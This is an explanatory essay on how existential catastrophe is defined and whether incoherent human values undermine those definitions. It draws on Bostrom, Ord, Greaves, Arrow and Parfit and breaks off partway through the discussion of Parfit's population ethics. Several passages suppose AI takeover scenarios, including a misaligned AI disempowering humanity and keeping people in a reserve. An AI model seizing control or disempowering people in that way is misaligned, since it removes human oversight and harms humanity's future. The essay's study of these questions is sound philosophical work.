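# Definitions of existential catastrophe and the objection that human values are incoherent

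## The two kinds of existential catastrophe and the objection from incoherent values

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been, and an existential risk is the chance of such an event. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Some philosophers argue that lowering existential risk, even slightly, does more good than almost anything else people could do.

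One half of the definition is easier to apply than the other. Anyone could check, in principle, whether humans still exist. Judging whether a world full of living people has lost most of its potential requires a standard of value that ranks possible futures and, in some versions, measures how much better one is than another. Critics doubt that human values provide such a standard. Their doubt matters especially for warnings about AI, because many of these warnings describe futures in which people survive but are no longer in control.

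### Three wordings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) made two changes to this definition. In the new version, an existential risk threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, where that life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

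The definition includes the word "premature" because everything ends eventually. Bostrom counts it as a success if humanity lasts until the universe runs down and realises a good part of its potential. The word "desirable" makes the definition's dependence on values explicit, but Bostrom was already relying on the idea in 2002, when he admitted that some of his scenarios could not be classified without knowing what is desirable.

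In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction, which Ord thought superfluous to mention because an extinct humanity has no potential left, as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (2020), which compares these definitions, quotes two further remarks by Ord. He left the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of the potential be gone and very little remain. He also deliberately did not define how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential.

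So all three wordings cover both extinction and a permanent ruin that leaves survivors. Below, an extinction claim is a claim that some event may kill all humans, and a non-extinction claim is a claim that some event may permanently ruin humanity's future while humans survive.

### Two futures with survivors

Greaves constructs a case in which a totalitarian regime seizes the whole world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms and hopes to overthrow the regime within a lifetime. But the rulers have an AI technology that makes their power permanent, and only their inner circle knows this. Humanity has not gone extinct, but people may live like this for as long as the species lasts.

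Whether a totalitarian regime counts as an existential catastrophe depends mostly on whether it is permanent. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but not existential, since humanity could eventually recover. If humanity could never recover, the same regime would meet the definition.

The other case is harder because it is gentler. Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals are not those its makers meant to give it, takes control of the world and keeps humans much as humans keep giant pandas. People do not want pandas to die out, so they set up reserves and breeding centres, but people alone decide how much land pandas get. An AI with a mild liking for humans could likewise set aside one valley for a few million of them, keep them fed and healthy, and use the rest of the planet, and whatever it can reach beyond it, for purposes that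 mean nothing to anyone in the valley.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a list of possible outcomes of superintelligence, includes a similar scenario called "Zookeeper", in which the survivors of an AI takeover live like animals in a zoo and are unhappy about it. Their unhappiness makes it easy to see that the outcome is bad. But the people in the valley might be perfectly content, and then it is much less clear what has gone wrong. One answer is that they have lost control of their future. Another is that trillions of people who might have lived never will. Someone could also reply that nothing much has gone wrong, particularly if the AI fills the rest of the universe with something worthwhile.

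### Expected value and population ethics

Writers on existential risk lean on two ideas that carry a good deal of the dispute.

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with one chance in ten of paying £50 has an expected value of £5. Bostrom applies the same arithmetic to the human future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, is then worth at least 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or a hundred million. This calculation requires knowing how much better a long future is than a short one, not just that it is better.

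Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. Its central problem arises even when a couple decides against having a child who would have had a happy life. The total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, implies that their decision makes the world worse, other things equal. On a "person-affecting" view, roughly the idea that an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for somebody, it is hard to see who has lost anything. Bostrom's calculation assumes, as the total view does, that the value of lives adds up and that it makes no difference whether a life already exists or has yet to begin. He offers this as a simplification and does not claim to have settled the matter.

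### Four things that go by the name of incoherence

Human values are incoherent if they conflict, shift or are circular, so that no single consistent ranking of futures represents them. This definition combines four different problems, and an argument that relies on one may get no support from the others.

One person's choices can be inconsistent. Suppose someone compares three flats in pairs on rent, size and commute, and from each pair chooses the flat that is better on two of these three measures. Flat A is the cheapest, the second largest and the farthest from work. Flat B is the second cheapest, the smallest and the closest to work. Flat C is the most expensive, the largest and the second closest to work. She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, so no ranking of the three flats matches her choices.

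An attempt to remove such a circle can fail. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices an inconsistency involving oranges and lowers them to the level of pears. The circle remains, because the agent still prefers apples to bananas, now prefers bananas to pears, and still prefers pears to apples. Her example concerns machines that try to make themselves more consistent, but it doesn't depend on the agent being a machine.

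People also disagree with one another. One parent may want a seaside holiday, the other the mountains, and the children a theme park. Each family member's ranking of holidays may be perfectly consistent, but "what the family wants" refers to nothing until they adopt a way of combining the rankings. Grace thinks such disagreement would probably outlast any amount of reflection. "Human values", she writes, "is not a single point"; different people's values occupy a whole region.

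Values also change with time or reflection. A man deciding whether to stop eating meat might become a vegetarian if he visits a slaughterhouse first and his uncle's farm a month later, but keep eating meat with a clear conscience if he makes the visits in the other order. In both cases he would call the result his considered view. Grace suspects that reflection generally works this way, and that one person could reach different conclusions depending on fairly arbitrary features of the process.

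Finally, some principles look right individually but cannot all be true. A teacher might believe that equally good work deserves equal marks, and also that extra effort deserves a higher mark. If two pupils hand in equally good essays, one after a week's struggle and the other after an hour, any marks she gives will break one of her principles. The conflict arises even though she has not changed her mind and is not disagreeing with anyone. Population ethics has many conflicts of this sort, between principles for comparing whole populations.

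### The objection, premise by premise

The incoherence objection is that claims relying on "human values" or "humanity's potential" fail because those terms don't refer to any coherent standard.

1. The claim is that some event may kill all humans, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.
2. To call the event a catastrophe, one needs a standard of value that ranks a future with humans far above a future without them.
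3. The standard must come from human values, since the warning speaks for humanity as a whole.
4. Human values are incoherent, so they yield no such ranking.
5. Therefore the claim that the event would be a catastrophe fails.

Against a non-extinction claim, premise 2 changes, and premise 1 and the conclusion change to match.

1. The claim is that some event may permanently ruin humanity's future while humans survive.
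2. **(Here the versions differ.)** To say that the event has happened at all, one needs a standard of value that ranks futures with humans in them against each other, and that says the loss is large.
3. The standard must come from human values, since the warning speaks for humanity as a whole.
4. Human values are incoherent, so they yield no such ranking.
5. Therefore nothing determines which events the claim is about.

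Even if the objection succeeds against a claim about extinction, the forecast that everybody may die is unaffected, and a listener can supply her own reasons for minding. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, appeals simply to the fact that most people do not want themselves, their families or their friends to be killed. That preference hardly needs a theory of humanity's potential. It explains why mass death is terrible for those alive, but not what, if anything, would be bad about humanity dwindling away peacefully because people stopped having children. It also doesn't support Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives.

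If the objection succeeds against a claim about a non-extinction catastrophe, that claim may no longer forecast anything. The obvious repair is to forecast a descriptive event instead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses three separate endpoints: biological extinction, permanent loss of civilisation, and irreversible disempowerment, in which humans lose the ability to steer their collective future. Whether humans have lost that ability is a messy but mostly factual question. Calling disempowerment a catastrophe is a separate value judgement that still needs an argument. Joe Carlsmith makes that judgement an explicit premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and grants that it can be questioned. Someone who expects the AI systems in charge to create a good future will think humanity's loss of control is much less bad.

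Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general, so gradual evolution into a new species does not count as extinction. Under a strict reading, an AI that killed every human and survived would not have ended Earth-originating intelligent life. Yet in 2002 Bostrom listed a superintelligence that annihilates humankind among his extinction scenarios. In 2013 he classed the replacement of biological minds by unconscious machines as a flawed future, a category he says requires a value judgement. Even the claim that AI would kill everyone therefore raises a question of value once someone asks whether the machines are worthy successors.

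### Who presses it

Few writers state the objection in exactly this form. Bostrom came close to raising it against his own view in 2002, but replied that some scenarios would be disasters under most reasonable interpretations of "desirable". In 2013 he gave an example he expected nearly everyone to accept: a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers unused.

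Grace supplies most of the material for this objection, but she is attacking a different claim, a step in the argument for AI risk which says that the goals of advanced AI systems will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. She argues that human values fill a region, so a future shaped by an AI whose values fall inside that region need be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other human. She is left with the question of how close to human values an AI's values must be. She does not conclude that "bad by human lights" is meaningless, and her argument would fail if it were.

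Another critic, commenting on the Convergence Analysis article, objected to the "radical utopianism and valuation of imaginary lives" beneath the dominant concept of existential risk. The critic's complaint is that the standard is wrong, not that there is none. Some researchers avoid the problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, sets aside the difficulty of defining alignment with all of humanity and counts an AI system powerful enough to transform the world as misaligned if humans could not survive its deployment.

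Premise 4 looks like the weakest point in both versions. It infers from the incoherence of human values that they do not rank these particular futures, and the everyday examples suggest that this inference can fail. The flat-hunter who goes round in circles over A, B and C will still take any of them over a burnt-out shell, and the family that cannot choose between the sea and the mountains will agree not to spend the fortnight in an airport. An endless dictatorship may be like the airport, an option that people would reject even if their values were inconsistent or in conflict. The contented valley looks more like the mountains, since some people would mourn that future and others might accept it. This leaves open how much consistency and agreement a non-extinction claim about AI needs from human values, and whether extinction claims need any less.

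## What the definitions of existential catastrophe require of a standard of value

A claim's vulnerability to the incoherence objection depends first on which definition of existential catastrophe the speaker is using. Greaves discusses four kinds, based on premature extinction, the value an event actually destroys, the expected value it destroys, and humanity's potential. People who disagree about almost everything that makes a future good could still agree on how to apply the extinction definition. To apply the other three, they need a standard of value that measures how large a loss is.

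### Premature extinction

The crudest version counts only the extinction of the human species as an existential catastrophe. Greaves objects that it ignores timing and treats evolution into a new species as a disaster, two problems that Bostrom's wording already avoids. She adds that location doesn't matter, since people who had settled equally good homes on other planets could survive the ruin of the Earth. Her revised version is the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

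Applying this wording doesn't require ranking futures, but values guided Greaves in choosing it. She picks intelligence and sentience because she thinks they explain why losing humans would be worse than losing another species. In a footnote she allows that an AI without feelings might replace humanity and then create great numbers of other beings with excellent lives, and that this need not be an existential catastrophe. Accepting that exception means judging a future by how well its inhabitants live rather than by who is alive in it. The word "premature" also needs some judgement, because no one uses it to mean merely "earlier than physics requires". On that reading, a species that lasted for trillions of years and died out a century before it had to would have suffered an existential catastrophe.

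Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, gives two cases that make it hard to decide whom the definition should cover. In the first, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and kinder species. If the definition covers only *Homo sapiens*, this improvement is an existential catastrophe. In the second, engineers upload a religious extremist's mind to a computer. The copies multiply, make themselves superintelligent, kill every human being, and go on to settle the cosmos and live happily. If the definition covers all intelligent life from Earth, this is not an existential catastrophe. Torres tentatively suggests covering the present population and any future population that we care about. This gives the expected answer in both cases, but it relies on our values to decide who belongs to the group and doesn't specify who "we" are.

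A larger problem is that an extinction definition leaves out catastrophes that don't kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. Thousands of years later a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades, and the last humans die. Under an extinction definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though the regime had done most of the damage long before. Greaves adds the examples of a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support.

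### The value actually lost

To include such cases, Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. On one version of this definition, which depends on actual outcomes, the event must cause the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She defines that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. It excludes the pleasures of aliens who never hear of us, because those would continue either way.

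Applying this definition means comparing three histories: what happened, what would have happened without the event, and immediate extinction. Ranking the three is not enough. Someone may be certain that a flourishing world is better than a dictatorship, and a dictatorship better than extinction, without knowing whether the dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction or nearly as good as flourishing. Whether the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe depends on which is true.

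The definition has some odd consequences. Nobody can be sure at the time whether an event qualifies, because a regime that looks permanent may fall after eighty years. Even a small kindness can qualify. Greaves imagines that helping somebody across the road changes who is later born and so leads, a century later, to a permanent totalitarian takeover. She rejects the requirement that the harm be part of the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami are, because most of the value lost in any existential catastrophe, extinction included, lies in the long stretch of time afterwards. She finds it a little strange but harmless to count the road-crossing as an existential catastrophe, since nobody could have foreseen the takeover and so nobody had a reason not to help.

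### Expected value, with extinction as the yardstick

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a different argument to arrive at expected value. They change their example so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime, and ask whether the takeover counts as "permanent and drastic destruction" of potential under Bostrom's definition. If it doesn't, the definition misses the kind of event that people worried about existential risk want to prevent. If it does, and humanity then escapes, the loss was not permanent. They conclude that potential comes in degrees, and define an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large share of expected value.

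Suppose that the future is worth 100 before the takeover, on a scale where extinction is worth 0, that life under the regime is worth almost nothing, and that there is a one in a hundred chance of an escape that restores everything. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. If the rulers later make escape impossible, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count both events as existential catastrophes because each destroys most of the expected value that remained. If people do escape, expected value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

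"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" acknowledges that its definition depends heavily on the word "value". The word refers to whatever we care about and want in the world, and it has the same role as "desirable" in Bostrom's definition. People can therefore apply the definition once they have a standard of value, but it doesn't supply one.

Greaves turns the idea into an inequality. Let V be the value of a whole possible history of the world, including any value other than welfare that the evaluator recognises. E[V] is its expected value as things stand, C is the event in question, and X is immediate, painless extinction. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

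E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

The left side is the loss from C, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. The fraction α sets how close the first must come to the second. Greaves suggests 90%, says that 50% would also be reasonable, and accepts this vagueness because the concept is vague in the same way. If the future is worth 100 and extinction 0, a collapse that leaves 5 loses 95 and counts at either threshold. A milder collapse that leaves 30 loses 70, so it counts at 50% but not at 90%.

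The words "given C" can mean two things, and Greaves uses the secretly permanent dictatorship described earlier to distinguish them. Suppose the public knows only that a regime has taken over, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is permanent. Then proof of its permanence leaks out. One method, conditioning, keeps only the possibilities in which the leak happens. In nearly all of those the regime really is permanent, so expected value collapses and the leak counts as an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong, because the takeover caused the damage and the leak only revealed it.

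Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which considers what would follow if the leak happened in each possibility, holding fixed whatever was already true. In the 90% of possibilities where the regime can fall, the leaked proof would be false and the regime could still fall. Expected value therefore barely changes, so the leak doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, but the takeover still does.

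She also considers using objective chances, the real odds that the regime will last, regardless of what anyone knows. This handles the leak as well, but it requires deciding whether physics, biology or political science sets the odds, and she is inclined to stay with the probabilities that the evaluator's evidence supports. None of these choices affects V, because they change only the probability of each future, not its value.

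Expected value can distinguish a terrible event from an existential catastrophe. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one reader suggested the prehistoric Toba eruption as a past existential catastrophe, saying that only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans survived. Someone doubted this in a reply. The eruption would qualify only if the survivors were unlikely to recover, which the number of deaths alone does not show.

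E[V] may not exist, though. Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* argues that, on moral views that are impartial, additive and risk-neutral, our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for which the average is undefined. This can happen if the probabilities of enormously good and enormously bad futures fall too slowly, as those futures become more extreme, for the sum to settle on one figure. Both sides of the inequality would then be meaningless on such views, even if the evaluator's values were consistent. A V that is bounded above and below avoids this, because the average of a bounded quantity always exists, but the evaluator has to believe that value is bounded in both directions.

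### Three readings of "potential"

Most writers define existential catastrophe in terms of potential, and Greaves tries three ways of defining potential precisely. She tests them on the case of a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but which people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. She thinks this should count as an existential catastrophe. Ord seems to agree, since he includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery" in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes.

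If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, an evaluator can work it out without averaging over anything. But the best possible future under the dictatorship is as good as it was before, because the resistance might win and everything might then go splendidly. Humanity has therefore lost no potential, and the takeover is not a catastrophe. Greaves also doubts that events ever make a good future strictly impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle put even an extinct humanity back together. Dismissing that possibility as too remote to matter would already mean weighing futures by their probability.

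Doing so openly gives a second reading, in which potential means expected value. The dictatorship removes about 99% of that value, so it counts as a catastrophe.

Ord also considered defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. This fits the ordinary sense of the word quite well, since a gifted pupil who never studies still has potential. Greaves objects that many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes because people in them behave badly. If all of humanity acted for the best, dictators would dismantle their own regimes, so this definition would not count their rule as an existential catastrophe, though it was meant to.

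A defender could assume good behaviour only from the people outside the regime. If they have a 1% chance of success even when they do everything right, the future still has almost no expected value, so the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe after all. Greaves does not discuss this version, which would conflict with her conclusion that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value. But it would still involve averaging V over possible futures, so V would have to meet the same requirements as before.

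Convergence Analysis resists the conclusion in a different way, by distinguishing an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. If potential means expected value, an event that made such a future nearly certain would itself be an existential catastrophe. Those who want to keep the distinction have to define potential as something other than the value of the best possible future or the expected value of the future.

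The expected-value reading doesn't settle what makes a future good, either. Torres notes that a transhumanist, who hopes that people will become something more than human, may measure potential by growth in productivity and knowledge, while an anarcho-primitivist may think life reaches its potential when people go back to hunting and gathering. Torres adds that no facts could settle their disagreement. Under Greaves's definition, each would use a different V.

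### What V has to supply

The inequality doesn't require V to have a particular zero point or unit. Suppose someone doubles every value and adds 50. The future that was worth 100 is now worth 250, the collapse that was worth 5 is worth 60, and extinction has gone from 0 to 50. The loss from collapse is now 190 and the loss from extinction is 200, so the first is still 95% of the second. The added 50 cancels in each subtraction, and the doubling applies equally to both losses. Greaves makes the point about zero in a footnote.

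The definitions depend on how large one difference in value is compared with another. Temperature differences can be compared in the same way. If today's rise in temperature was twice yesterday's in Celsius, it was also twice yesterday's in Fahrenheit, even though "twice as hot" means different things on the two scales.

A nonlinear rescaling, by contrast, can change whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe. If we treat the three outcomes as certain and replace each value by its square root, the order stays the same, but the future is now worth 10, the collapse about 2.2 and extinction 0. The collapse now loses 78% of the value that extinction loses, so at α = 90% it no longer counts. Two people could therefore rank every possible future the same way and still disagree about which events are existential catastrophes.

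One way to measure the differences is with gambles. Suppose someone who ranks gambles by expected value finds C exactly as good as a lottery that gives humanity its ordinary prospects with probability p and immediate extinction otherwise. Then the loss from C is a fraction 1 − p of the loss from extinction, and C counts as an existential catastrophe when p is below 1 − α. At α = 90%, the valley where an AI keeps a few million contented humans is an existential catastrophe by the values of anyone who would trade it for a one-in-ten chance of humanity's ordinary prospects and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction.

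The evaluator's judgements can therefore be rough. If she can't decide whether p is 1% or 6%, she can still reach an answer. If she wavers between 5% and 40%, the answer depends on where she sets α. Either way, her preferences must be consistent enough to place C somewhere on the line, and the theorems on inconsistent values bear on this requirement.

E[V] requires a standard of value that measures how much better one future is than another, as well as ranking them. It is an average over all possible futures, and vast, unlikely ones can dominate it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity settles the galaxy, and that otherwise it lives well on Earth for as long as the planet lasts. Asha adds up lives, and values the earthbound future at 100 and the galactic one at a million. Ben values them at 100 and 200. Both value extinction at 0. Now suppose an event permanently rules out space travel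 and changes nothing else. For Asha, expected value falls from about 10,100 to 100, a loss of 99%, so the event is an existential catastrophe. For Ben, it falls from 101 to 100, a loss of about 1%, so it is not. They agree about the ranking and the probabilities, but disagree about how much better the galactic future is.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to definitions that assume Asha's answer for everyone. They point out that Bostrom's typology counts both a near-term nuclear extinction and a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress as existential catastrophes. They trace this to a combination of total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism (the view that the best choices are often those with the best expected effects on the far future), which they think few people hold. They also describe the expected-value definitions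 as more abstract versions of the same approach. That seems a fair description of how writers on existential risk tend to fill in V, but a less fair one of Greaves's inequality, which works just as well with Ben's values as with Asha's.

An evaluator whose V can measure losses well enough to identify those above 90% can also weigh smaller ones, and so may wonder what the threshold is for. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a choice about whether to form a strong world government. The government would remove a 1% risk of extinction this century, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. A 5% loss is far below any α that Greaves suggests, so it isn't an existential catastrophe. Yet the expected loss from forming the government is about five times the expected loss from the extinction risk it removes.

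### When the future is worth less than extinction

Extinction passes the test whenever the expected future is better than extinction by any amount. If X replaces C, the two brackets are identical, so the inequality requires only that the loss from extinction be greater than a fraction of itself, which is true of any loss above zero. An extinction claim therefore needs V only to rank the expected future above extinction, not to measure the difference. For a non-extinction claim, V must also determine roughly where C falls between the expected future and extinction.

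However, an event can count as an existential catastrophe without being very bad. Suppose the expected future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a century of mass torture −1000. Extinction then counts as an existential catastrophe although the loss is small on this scale, and so does any other event that reduces expected value by 0.95. Greaves warns that the benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. She assumes this for simplicity, and acknowledges that several views about population ethics and suffering cast doubt on it.

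The test fails if the expected future is worse than extinction. For example, if the expected future has a value of −10, extinction has a value of 0 and α is 0.9, the right side of the inequality is 0.9 × (−10 − 0), or −9. An event then counts if the loss it causes is greater than −9, so even an event that causes no loss counts.

| Event | Expected value afterwards | Cost | Counts as an existential catastrophe? |
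|---|---|---|---|
| Things get much worse | −50 | 40 | Yes |
| Nothing changes | −10 | 0 | Yes |
| Things get much better | −2 | −8 | Yes |
| Immediate extinction | 0 | −10 | No |

When the expected value of the future is negative, the inequality counts every event as an existential catastrophe except improvements that close at least 90% of the gap between the expected future and extinction. An event that raises the expected value from −10 to −2 therefore counts, and so does an event that has no effect.

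*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of a standard that puts the expected future below extinction without being especially pessimistic about human life. Suppose value has a ceiling, so that a happy society of a hundred billion people is already about as good as a future can be, but no floor, so that a hell ten times as large is about ten times as bad. Humanity might one day reach some 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. If somebody filled all of them with suffering, the result would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as far below zero as the ceiling is above it. Anyone who gives that outcome more than one chance in 10<sup>22</sup> must then conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation. *Beyond Existential Risk* presents this as a difficulty for the ceiling. The example also shows that a fairly ordinary intuition, that a good society doesn't become ten times better by becoming ten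 times bigger, can make the expected future worse than extinction.

Adding a condition that C must make things worse would remove the absurd rows from the table. But the threshold would still be −9, so even the slightest worsening would count. The definition needs a different standard for measuring losses. Greaves leaves open what it should be and thinks it would depend on why extinction isn't bad. If the reason is the harm that humans do to animals, for instance, one could measure losses against the value of human lives alone.

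Another option is the gap between the best and worst possible futures, one of several devices that *Beyond Existential Risk* lists for putting rival theories of value on a common scale. That gap is positive for anyone who thinks some futures are better than others. But V must then measure the most extreme physically possible futures, where people's judgements are probably least reliable.

### Definitions without words of value

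Greaves calls a definition of existential catastrophe purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts, and finds that among existing definitions only those in terms of premature extinction qualify. In correspondence with her, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Scientists in some fields discourage explicitly evaluative language, and they might find it easier to discuss existential risk using a definition without it. Disagreements about values would also affect such a definition differently.

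Greaves is not convinced that this favours a purely descriptive definition, but she thinks a partly descriptive one can be useful. An author can replace some of the wording of an evaluative definition with descriptive wording that, in the author's opinion, picks out the cases that matter. Her example is permanence. Suppose a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torment. By 2200 the sadist is dead and life is back to normal, but the victims outnumber everyone expected to live after that. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, so it counts as an existential catastrophe under the inequality. But in all the cases people actually worry about, the future is worse from then on. Greaves therefore includes "permanent" in her preferred definition, so that a large loss of expected value counts only if it lasts.

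The swap adds focus but may leave out what someone else considers the worst case. Whoever makes it relies on their own beliefs about what matters and what is likely. A reader who gives more weight to brief but enormous suffering could fairly object that the word "permanent" excludes it without argument.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three endpoints, partly to stop arguments from sliding unnoticed from "AI may do serious harm" to "AI may eliminate humanity". Yet one endpoint, disempowerment, means the permanent loss of "meaningful influence", and someone must decide how much influence is meaningful. The paper's general definition of existential AI risk also still refers to destroying or drastically curtailing humanity's future potential. Forecasters can use the three endpoints without agreeing on what potential is, but they cannot explain why the endpoints belong together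 without some view of what makes them bad.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe as such, and to treat separately the ethical questions of what would be bad about extinction and which forms of society are good or bad. Greaves's position is closer to this than the tone of either paper suggests. She would keep the concept of existential catastrophe evaluative and use it to motivate separate, less value-laden studies of particular events, such as an AI-enabled dictatorship that nobody can remove. The forecasts would look much the same under either plan. The plans differ in whether "existential catastrophe" refers to what people forecast or to their reason for caring about it.

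According to Greaves, if existential catastrophe is defined descriptively, people with different values can agree about which events are existential catastrophes but will disagree about how bad they are. An evaluative definition has them agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She thinks neither is clearly better for discussion.

Defining existential catastrophe by a standard of value can give strange results. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, points out that if a contented humanity that never leaves Earth counts as an existential catastrophe, then so would everyone in the world coming to reject the total view in population ethics. Arepo favours a totalising view but still thinks the terminology biases the discussion. People who had come to reject the total view would see nothing catastrophic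 in the change.

The choice of standard matters most when someone asks for the probability of an existential catastrophe. Suppose Asha and Ben both think there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a separate 40% chance that it takes control and keeps humans comfortable on Earth. Asha says the probability is 45%. Ben says 5%, because he thinks the comfortable future is about as good as what would have happened otherwise. A listener would assume that they disagree about what AI is likely to do. If asked about extinction and disempowerment separately, they would give identical answers, and could then argue about how bad it would be to live under AI control.

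## What formal results about inconsistent values imply for these definitions

Asha and Ben disagree about how much a galactic future is worth, but each has a V to put into Greaves's inequality. According to the incoherence objection, human values don't yield any V at all. The best support for this objection comes from a few proofs in economics and philosophy. Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about combining many people's rankings into one, Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems are about ranking populations of different sizes, and the money-pump argument is about a single person with circular preferences. All of them make it hard to measure losses, but they are much less of an obstacle to ranking the worst futures last.

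### Combining many people's rankings

Suppose three people each rank three futures: humanity settles the galaxy, stays on Earth in comfort, or merges with machines.

- Ana: galaxy, Earth, machines
- Bashir: Earth, machines, galaxy
- Carla: machines, galaxy, Earth

They vote on the futures two at a time. The galaxy beats the Earth by two votes to one, the Earth beats the machines, and the machines beat the galaxy. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

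Arrow, an economist, asked in 1951 whether any other procedure would do better. Instead of examining voting methods one at a time, he listed conditions that a good procedure might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's.
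- The group's ordering of any two options depends only on how people order those two.

He proved that no procedure meets all five when there are more than two options.

The political scientist William Riker took this to mean that there is no coherent "will of the people", and someone could draw the same conclusion about "humanity's potential". But the theorem is about procedures that must work for every possible combination of rankings, and it doesn't show that the rankings people actually have would produce a circle. Arrow's condition that a procedure must respect unanimous preferences even helps defend the concept of existential risk. If a permanent tyranny were added to the list and Ana, Bashir and Carla all put it last, any procedure that met this condition would have to rank the tyranny below the other three futures, whatever it did with those three.

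The usual replies loosen one of the conditions. Suppose people disagree only about how far humanity should spread, and each likes a future less the further it is from their favourite distance. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such people always gives a ranking, with the median voter's favourite on top. This result probably helps less with whole futures, because people care about several things, such as freedom, population size and whether the inhabitants are human.

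Another reply is to have people grade futures instead of ranking them. If an odd number of people mark every future as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, the group can order the futures by their median grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method meets all five of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. It suits this topic rather well, because calling a future catastrophic is more like grading it than ranking it. However, people have to mean the same thing by their grades. If one person's "terrible" is another's "poor", the grades carry no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies. Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers things doesn't avoid the problem either, unless those strengths can be compared between people.

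Another option is to let ties be intransitive, so that the galaxy ties with the Earth and the Earth with the machines, but the galaxy beats the machines. Allan Gibbard proved that the procedures this allows all give a veto to each member of some privileged group. If the group includes everybody, society prefers one option to another when everyone does, and never when anyone prefers the opposite. That rule might be good enough for identifying catastrophes, though it would be hopeless for setting a budget.

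Arrow's theorem may also apply to one person's values. In 1954 Kenneth May treated criteria as voters and argued that we should expect circular preferences like the flat-hunter's whenever rent, size and commute pull in different directions. Susan Hurley replied that moral values aren't like voters. A voting procedure has to handle any rankings voters might have, but a value such as equality can rank two given futures in only one way. If she is right, a person's way of weighing their values needn't work for every imaginable combination of rankings, and the theorem doesn't hold without that requirement.

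### Comparing populations of different sizes

Arrow's problem arises even when every possible future contains the same people. But futures also differ in how many people they contain, and the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 why this causes separate problems.

Suppose a billion people have excellent lives, at 100 on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. Adding another billion people elsewhere, with good lives at 50 and no effect on the original billion, doesn't seem to make things worse. Moving everyone to 80 would then raise both the total and the average and remove the inequality, which looks like an improvement. Two billion people at 80 therefore seem no worse than one billion at 100.

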